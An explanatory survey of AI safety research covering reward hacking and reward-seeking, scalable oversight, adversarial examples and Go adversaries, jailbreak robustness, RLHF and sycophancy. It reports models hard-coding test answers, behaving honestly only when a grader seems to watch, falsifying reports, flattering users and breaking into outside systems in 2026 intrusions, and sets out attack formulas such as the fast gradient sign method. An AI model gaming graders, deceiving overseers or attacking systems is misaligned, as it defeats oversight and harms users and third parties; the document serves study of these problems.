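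*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training an agent when its true objective takes too long to check each time. A cleaning robot's objective might be that a user would be pleased with the office after inspecting it for several hours. Nobody has time to do that for every judgment training requires, so developers use a quicker substitute, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed letting an agent see its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and learn which easily measured signals predict the reward on the rest. One test would be for an agent to learn Atari games while requesting the score only a handful of times. The paper also suggested training a model to predict the reward a person would give, an approach that became central to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

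Of the other two problems, one arises while a system learns and the other because it has learned too little. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but some experiments are too dangerous to try even once. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats *distribution shift* as most worrying when a system makes bad decisions with no sign that its surroundings are unfamiliar.

### Which problems more ability would solve

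Safe exploration and distribution shift are problems of competence, so greater ability would largely solve them. Amodei and colleagues attributed both to poor training data or to a model too simple for its task. A robot that understood electricity would not need to test the outlet, and one that knew what a factory was would notice that it had left the office.

A wrong objective, by contrast, does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Reward hacking gets worse with ability, because a more capable system can find hacks that a simpler one would miss. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that this might explain why so few people had studied the problem. The systems of 2016 were usually too simple to hack their rewards dangerously, and developers could correct the hacks they found without much harm.

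Scalable oversight also gets harder as systems improve, because their work becomes more difficult to check while people's ability to check it stays the same. A better understanding of the room can prevent side effects when the robot would otherwise fail to predict that the vase will fall. But if the robot predicts the fall and its objective gives it no reason to avoid breaking the vase, more capability only gives it more ways to do damage.

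The list therefore already included both meanings of AI safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could review a substantial body of research on exploration and distribution shift. There was much less research on wrong objectives, and the paper called its own suggestions there preliminary. Researchers who wanted quick results in 2016 had good reason to begin with competence failures, because existing systems had them.

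### The list applied to real incidents

The robot's accidents were all imaginary, but Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared the list of problems with real incidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They posted the paper online in 2024 but cited nothing newer than 2020, so they probably wrote it around 2020, before chatbots came into wide use. They were at New York University's AI Now Institute and presented the paper as an early contribution to a workshop. It covers safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight, but not reward hacking or distribution shift.

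Their examples of unsafe exploration are the Uber crash in Tempe and a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which Tesla's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Both companies were collecting data on public roads to improve their software, which put other people at risk. Applying the term to companies stretches it, since in the 2016 paper exploration means a machine trying actions to learn what reward they bring. The broader use is still helpful, because no change to a learning algorithm can stop a company from testing unfinished software among pedestrians.

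AI safety also had terms for a machine whose supervisor is absent and for one that people can safely interrupt. Raji and Dobbe point out that both companies had provided for these situations. Uber recorded video of its operators but seldom watched it, and the Tesla driver could have taken control but relied on Autopilot too much to be ready. The technical safeguards existed, but the terms didn't cover whether anyone would use them.

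Raji and Dobbe overstate this when they write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. The NTSB listed Uber's failings only as contributing causes, and the title of its press release on the Tesla crash begins with driver errors. But the NTSB found that both companies had made inattention more likely.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations. Netflix released customers' anonymized viewing records for the contest, researchers showed how to identify people in them, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after a class action. The harm came from the company's decision to release the records, not from anything unexpected in the recommendation software. Raji and Dobbe argue that talk of side effects assumes a well-meaning designer, when the people who control a system may knowingly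 put their own interests above those of others. They also include harms from the process of building AI, such as the use of millions of people's faces to train facial recognition and the poor pay of workers who label data.

Much of this falls under AI ethics, which Amodei and colleagues had deliberately left to others. To that extent, the two papers disagree about what the field should cover and not about how accidents happen. But the definition of an accident leaves a gap. If a company foresees a harm and accepts it, the harm is neither an accident, because it was expected, nor misuse in the ordinary sense.

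Scalable oversight fits its example best. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that was supposed to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles, which were a substitute for what doctors wanted it to know. According to Raji and Dobbe, doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer after a trial of a new drug that included only four lung cancer patients, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

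Raji and Dobbe give this as a reason the project closed, but that cannot be right, because they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article about the closure. It matters more that no doctor ever trusted the system enough to use it on real patients. They conclude that machine learning may be unsuitable for some jobs, and contrast the cancer adviser with IBM's genomics product, which works with consistently recorded data and was the most successful Watson launch up to then.

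Raji and Dobbe picked four incidents to match three definitions, so the incidents can show that the vocabulary is incomplete, but not how often it fails. They wrote that investigators hardly ever blame such failures on a technological malfunction. The intrusions of 2026 only partly support them, since lax containment and monitoring do not explain why Mythos 5 attacked. Raji later co-wrote a paper about AI systems that do not work at all. However, the problem that grew most was reward hacking, which she and Dobbe had left out.

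### From the spinning boat to reward-seeking

The best-known early example of reward hacking is a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the race. The software steering it had no representation of the designers or of the race they wanted. Training had made movements that earned points more likely, and circling earned many points.

Language models now hack their rewards in more varied ways. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on the test data or play down problems in their work. The more important change since the boat may be in why systems do this. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned behaviour in AI systems, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly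 (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026).

Unlike the boat, which hacked its reward without seeking it, a model can seek reward and still do its task as intended. Suppose a programming model sees that it could pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers, but solves the task honestly because it thinks a grader would probably catch it. Its developers get the behaviour they wanted, but they can't rely on it if the model comes to believe that nobody is checking.

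Good behaviour therefore cannot show whether a model is a reward-seeker. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, addressed this by changing what a model believed about its grader, the program or model that scores its work. They trained the model further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated a claim about what the grader scores highly as true. Stating the claim in a prompt is unreliable because a model may not believe what it reads there.

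Even then, one belief would not be enough. If a model learns that its grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python) and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have concluded that users like them too, or the documents may just have put them in its mind. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops, and another copy learned the opposite. They then calculated:

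grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the leadership prefers loops) − (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and the leadership prefers them)

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. Højmark and colleagues ran the same comparison with users and with a fictional EU regulation in place of the leadership.

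The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, which had included no safety training. The grader gap generally grew from early to late versions. The gaps stayed small when they set users, leadership and the regulation against one another, so the model had not simply become more obedient to authority.

The result held for honesty as well as coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish its task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task had little effect on the early version's behaviour but a large effect on the late version's.

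The researchers tested the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or the leadership, and on short Python tasks the measure identified the favoured party each time.

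This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew in one training run, but not that such training always increases it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The result may depend on the model or on the amount and kind of training. Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking goes further than these two experiments support.

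### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework, presented in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups.

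*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reasons about training in a way similar to natural selection. It applies the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In the paper's simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait tended to accompany either good actions or bad ones. The trait became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones. It could not spread if no available action had it.

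The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from a simplified model published earlier in 2026, *Physics of RL*. The model divides a system's attempts into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it relies on ordinary skill at the task. It elaborates on the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in this case would be:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b)

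Here p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, a is the average reward those attempts earn, b is the average for the rest, and dp/dt is how fast p changes. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.25 when p is 50%, so a rare habit spreads slowly at first, even if it earns more reward. Meanwhile, ordinary skill improves with practice, and b may catch up with a before the habit becomes common.

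Adding more kinds of task can lead reward-seeking to overtake task-specific learning. Knowing where dirt collects in one office is of little use to a cleaning robot in the next building, but finding out what the inspector looks at helps it everywhere. Each time this habit earns reward, the robot becomes more likely to try it on other tasks. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it took over.

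This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average from the start, and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. Either assumption could be false. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably generalises well too. Varied training could strengthen many useful abilities in the same way. The o3 experiment cannot test the prediction because it compared stages of one run. A test would need to compare runs with more and less varied training.

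Varied training is a standard way to prepare a system for unfamiliar situations. If the prediction is correct, this remedy for distribution shift could also encourage reward-seeking.

### The other four problems by 2026

The problem of scalable oversight grew along with reward hacking, and it also changed. In 2016 the main difficulty was that people had too little time to check everything. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's six authors, now also wants to know whether a model deliberately underperforms or has an objective it would not admit to. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one AI system on a large collection of experiments on another, so that the first can answer such questions about the second. It is a research plan and does not yet include evidence that people could trust the answers.

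Side effects remain a problem, but the mathematical penalties that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed for them now get little attention. In the intrusions of 2026, the side effects fell on strangers' computer systems, much as they fell on the vase in the paper's example of a cleaning robot. Explicit limits and more training in restraint helped, and neither required a formula for measuring impact.

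Safe exploration in its original form has declined most in importance, at least for language models. They do much of their learning from text and in closed computer environments, where a bad experiment breaks nothing of value. The danger returns when the environment is not really closed, as the intrusions showed, but developers now treat that mainly as a containment problem.

Distribution shift can now lead to harm in a different way. The cleaning robot does harm in the factory because it fails to notice that its surroundings are different, whereas a reward-seeker may do harm because it notices that a grader is absent or easy to fool. Meinke thinks this kind of generalisation explains OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, since training surely never rewarded the models for breaking into that company, but pursuing a high score could have led them to do it. His explanation would be stronger with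 evidence that the models would have stopped once they believed the break-in could not raise their score.

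## Adversarial examples and the changing meaning of robustness

*Robustness* means performing as intended on inputs that are unusual, changed or chosen by an attacker. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues discussed unusual inputs under the heading of distribution shift, but did not cover attackers or other security problems. Researchers were already studying attacks in a separate field, which began with a discovery about image classifiers and now deals mostly with language models. Robustness for an image classifier means giving the right answer, but researchers now also use the word for a chatbot's ability to withhold answers when it should.

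### The ostrich and the panda

A tiny change to a photograph cannot turn a bus into a bird, so a network that recognises objects well should ignore it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this assumption. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network f give the wrong label:

f(x + r) = l

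They found a barely visible change of this kind for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although it had recognised the originals correctly and a person could hardly tell the two sets apart. They named the altered pictures *adversarial examples*.

Random noise has a much weaker effect. When the researchers added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still identified about half correctly, but it identified none after much smaller changes designed to fool it. These deliberately altered pictures also often fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

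*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that adversarial examples work because many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can raise every pixel that has a positive weight and lower every pixel that has a negative one. If the weights have an average size of m, this raises the total by εmn. With 100,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total rises by 7.

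Neural networks are more complicated than this, but engineers design them to behave in a nearly linear way because that makes them easier to train. The same trick therefore works on them approximately:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that a network with parameters θ makes on picture x when the correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how changing each pixel's value affects the error, and the sign function keeps only the direction of change that increases it. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the *fast gradient sign method*. They applied it to a photograph that a network had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They set ε to 0.007, roughly the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. The new picture looked the same, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

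### Training against the worst case

One remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise barely reduced it.

But those examples came from a single step along the gradient, and attackers soon learned to take several. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a more general goal, which was to train against the worst change an attacker could make within a stated limit. For pictures, the goal is usually:

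min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no pixel in δ exceeds 8/255

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker takes a picture x with the correct label y and chooses the change δ that makes the network's loss L as large as possible, without changing any pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. The developer then adjusts the parameters θ to make this worst-case loss, averaged over all the pictures, as small as possible. Nobody can find the exact worst δ for a large network, so the training program takes several small steps that increase the loss and trims any pixel change that exceeds the limit. Training commonly uses ten steps per picture, which makes each round take about nine times as much computation as usual.

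The formula defined the attacker precisely and gave researchers a score to improve, but the score has improved slowly. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs and trucks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained in this way, the newest from 2024. The most robust one labelled 75.28% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. Without an attack it got 93.6% right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set, the robust models averaged 73% on normal pictures and 47% under an attack with half the pixel limit.

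Part of the loss of accuracy on normal pictures comes from comparing older designs with the best new ones. But when Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss still ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four tests. A company using a robust model would have this lower accuracy even if nobody tampered with its pictures.

However, a score of 75% is closer to human performance than it looks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% by training on 300 million synthetic pictures, and predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy to a plateau near 90%. In a small study, people's accuracy on the altered pictures also levelled off at around 90%, because the attack sometimes changes a tiny picture so much that the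 original label no longer fits. The test still uses that label, so it marks a network wrong for missing an object that people can't recognise either. Even so, the researchers estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

### Knocking over the stop sign

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against small changes to pictures, and others had shown that at least 18 of them were weaker than reported. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* who would carry out such attacks. Ian Goodfellow, who had also worked on the ostrich and panda examples, was a co-author.

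The defence papers typically assumed that the attacker was given a randomly chosen picture and could make only a tiny change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face these limits, and found no convincing example. Spammers compose their images from scratch to get past filters. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video to avoid detection, and their viewers accept the visible change.

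OpenAI warned that attackers could use adversarial examples against autonomous vehicles, and papers often imagined a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Four months before their paper, the Uber car in Tempe had killed a pedestrian with no attacker involved. Better resistance to tiny changes in pixels would probably not have saved her, since the software failed by discarding its record of her movement.

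Gilmer and colleagues objected to calling this work security but accepted that there could be other reasons to do it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) gave measuring progress as one such reason. Even when a system is more accurate than people, an attacker can often reduce it to random guessing, which is far worse than the most uninformed human would do. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. They described robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", which would mean that a system could become better than any human at its task and still be easy to fool.

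### Superhuman players that lose to a bad one

Go was a good test of robustness because programs had far surpassed the best human players, and because an attacker makes ordinary legal moves, so researchers don't have to invent a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary to play against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but could not see the network's parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

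KataGo chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers estimated that with 4,096 steps of search per move it was much stronger than the best humans, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate drops only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually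 certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, the method also used with the panda images, by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against that same version using 4,096 steps of search, with a slightly different ring.

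In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They expected Go to be unusually favourable to the defender, since the attacker has few legal moves and people can easily teach a novice to avoid the trap. Newly trained adversaries still beat all three defences.

| Defence | Newly trained adversary's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
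|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 91%, by a new trick without a ring | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, different adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

In the nine-round defence, the researchers repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had practised against. The adversary that beat it in 81% of games was new to it and took less than 5% as much computing power to train as the final version had. People see only subtle differences between the rings and can defend against all of them in much the same way. KataGo apparently learned to handle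 particular rings without learning what they had in common.

The third defence tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which does not work this way, to play at a professional level, but the ring strategy beat it too. They now suspect that the cause is self-play, because a program that practises only against itself rarely meets a strategy that it would never use.

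The defences made attacks harder, but not impossible. More search made the defended programs harder to beat, and the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

Still, this is a competence failure in a system that on average plays better than any human. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, including by professionals, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had found the weakness. Ordinary opponents had no reason to build such strange positions. Wins against ordinary opponents are therefore weak evidence of how a system will do against someone looking for its worst mistake.

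### When the right answer is a refusal

An attack on a language model is usually an input written to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as helping to build a weapon. Researchers call such an input a *jailbreak*, and they call a model robust if it resists jailbreaks.

The delivery robot shows how much the meaning of robustness has changed. Suppose a vandal paints a pattern on a wall that makes the robot mistake a child for a shadow. He is exploiting a weakness in the robot's vision, so better vision would defeat him. But better vision would help a customer who talks the robot into delivering a bomb, because he needs the robot to be good at its job.

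A language model that knows no chemistry is useless to a poisoner, however easy it is to jailbreak. Robustness to jailbreaks became important because models had acquired abilities that people could misuse. Research still called "robustness" therefore moved from failures of competence towards misuse.

The two kinds of robustness still overlap. A model that complies with a jailbreak has often failed to recognise a request it would have refused if it had been stated plainly. The attacker uses this failure to gain access to the model's other abilities. This is one reason the old methods remained useful. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other, much as the min-max formula pits changes to an image against a network.

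*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the formula itself is harder to apply to language models because it needs a limit on what the attacker may change. Researchers needed that limit for pictures because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer, so it doesn't count as an attack. But a language model should never give working instructions for a bomb, whatever the input. That goal doesn't imply any particular limit, so researchers usually let the attacker type anything.

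The formula also needs a loss, and researchers have no agreed way to calculate one for harm. They often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through every harmful answer that the judge misses. Human judges only partly solve the problem, because non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

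A defence must also keep the model useful, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. For an image classifier, researchers can measure the loss of usefulness as Bunzel did, by counting mistakes on normal images. This is harder for language models, which have no fixed list of tasks. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams that report different results may have tested different systems. Attempts to hijack an agent are easier to measure, because researchers can check whether the agent sent an email it should not have sent.

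One objection that Rando and colleagues answer is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true in general, but distinguish between a model's average resistance and its resistance to the best attack anyone can find. KataGo's history supports the distinction, since it too became very good at resisting attacks that had already been used against it. But their title goes further than their argument supports, because if nobody can measure robustness reliably, it is also hard to show that there has been no progress.

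Another objection is that the problem looks harder only because researchers now study realistic attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged in 2018. People do try to misuse language models, and they aren't bound by a limit such as 8/255 on the change to each pixel. In studying them, researchers gave up the precise score that had made results on images easy to compare.

Rando and colleagues think that demonstrations of real dangers are valuable even when the harm is hard to define, but that scientific work should concentrate on narrow problems with exact rules, as the research on pictures did. Gilmer's question about who would attack in that way would then apply again. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who have not solved the narrow problem after a decade have little hope of solving the broad one.

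## Training on human feedback: one method for present harms and future risks

A chatbot usually refuses to explain how to build a bomb because its developer trained it to. Much of that training uses *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. Developers use the same method to make chatbots helpful, polite and less toxic. RLHF is the best argument that work on present harms and future risks can share methods, because people worried about very capable machines did much to develop it before companies used it in ordinary products.

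### Learning a goal from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to train AI systems on goals that people recognise but struggle to specify. It is hard to write a formula for how good scrambled eggs are, for example, though anyone can see when they are burnt. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, included Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wrote that the difficulty of specifying goals underlay recent concerns about misalignment, and cited that paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

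In their method, a system practises a task while a program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give clips scores that predict these choices, and the system practises to raise the scores its behaviour receives. All these steps happen at the same time.

The reward model's predictions follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

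P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the score of clip A. Suppose that in clip A a delivery robot waits for a child to cross, and in clip B it swerves around her. If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters, as with the Elo ratings of chess players. If the person chooses A, training widens the difference a little. If the person chooses B, training narrows the difference almost three times as strongly, because the prediction was further off.

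The researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips and land upright. On eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a score, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the score itself. Atari games were harder, and with human feedback the system never got past the first level of *Qbert*. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, so the method was a partial answer to scalable oversight.

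A learned score can still be wrong. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a system playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies went on indefinitely. This was reward hacking against a learned score. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

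Early language models also had a goal problem, because their developers trained them to predict the next word on a web page rather than to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to address this problem in OpenAI's GPT-3. The project came from OpenAI's alignment team, and Christiano and Leike were again co-authors.

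About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so the reward model could learn a lot from each one. Finally, the model practised answering prompts in order to maximise:

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

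The first term is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the language model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before reinforcement learning began. Subtracting the second term penalises the language model for giving answers that differ greatly from its earlier ones, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike any that people have ranked.

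The result, InstructGPT, came in three sizes, and the contractors preferred it to GPT-3 at every size. They chose the largest version's answers over those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and even preferred the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took under 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, improving alignment was then a better investment than building a bigger model. This gave companies a commercial reason to use the method.

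InstructGPT's record on harm was more mixed.

| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Inventing facts when working from a supplied text | 21%, down from 41% |
| Toxic text after an instruction to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text with no such instruction | About the same |
| Toxic text after an instruction to be toxic | Much more |
| Social bias in paired sentences | No improvement |

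The toxicity results suggest that InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, whether or not those instructions were to be polite. This makes misuse easier, and Ouyang and colleagues called it perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. The bias tests measure whether a model assigns a higher probability to one sentence of a pair than to the other. InstructGPT did worse on them when instructed to be respectful, but perhaps only because that instruction made it more confident in all its outputs.

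The researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged so much because they had told the contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved.

Ouyang and colleagues admitted that work on current models does not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. They defended it as a way to learn what works, and noted that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a building block. They therefore hoped the same technique would help both customers in 2022 and people who might later have to control far more capable systems.

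### Whose preferences the model learns

Researchers concerned with fairness had already found that making a language model less toxic could make it worse for some of its users. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four detoxification techniques, none of them RLHF, on GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One technique roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on African American English than on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times higher with another technique at full strength.

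The fault lay in the data all four techniques relied on, which consisted of comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Labellers who did not know African American English often mistook it for abuse. Many of the truly toxic comments were about minorities, so the techniques also treated the names of those groups as signs of toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that detoxification did more damage to African American English than to white-aligned English.

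Ouyang and colleagues knew of this problem and cited Xu's paper. RLHF replaces toxicity labels with preferences, but people still have to supply those preferences. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues used fixed rules to rewrite a standard test of reward models in African American English. All 17 reward models they tried were less accurate on the rewritten test at predicting which answer was better, by 4 percentage points on average. One model gave a higher score to a refusal when a user asked in standard English for a partner's phone PIN, but to the answer that revealed the PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

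It is less clear whether reward models mark down the dialect itself. All 17 gave the rewritten answers lower scores, but on pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 scored the dialect version higher on average, though often only slightly. The rewritten answers may have scored lower because they sounded unnatural. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they were not answers to prompts, and reward models normally score answers.

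Human feedback can also hide a prejudice without removing it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compares the adjectives that models associate with African Americans when a prompt names the group and when it only quotes someone using African American English. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback, but did not do so for its predecessor, GPT-3. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for the named group rose from 0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, while that for speakers of the dialect stayed at about −1. The two models may differ in other ways, but the pattern makes sense because labellers can easily recognise an insult to a named group, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat dialects equally.

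Part of the problem arises before anyone gives feedback. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and filters disproportionately remove it.

Ouyang and colleagues stated openly whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and followed rules that OpenAI had written. The prompts came from customers OpenAI had picked from a waiting list, which began with its employees' contacts. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

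The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent such disagreement. A 73% preference for answer A may mean that each person would pick A about three times in four, or that 73 people in 100 always want A and the other 27 always want B. The formula gives A the same one-point lead in both cases, and training then pushes the model towards A for everybody. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to a minority's preferences when a text particularly affects that group, or building models that different groups could adapt.

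### When people prefer agreement

Researchers worried about misalignment found a different fault in the same data. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's views even when those views are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

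In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. These ratings, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

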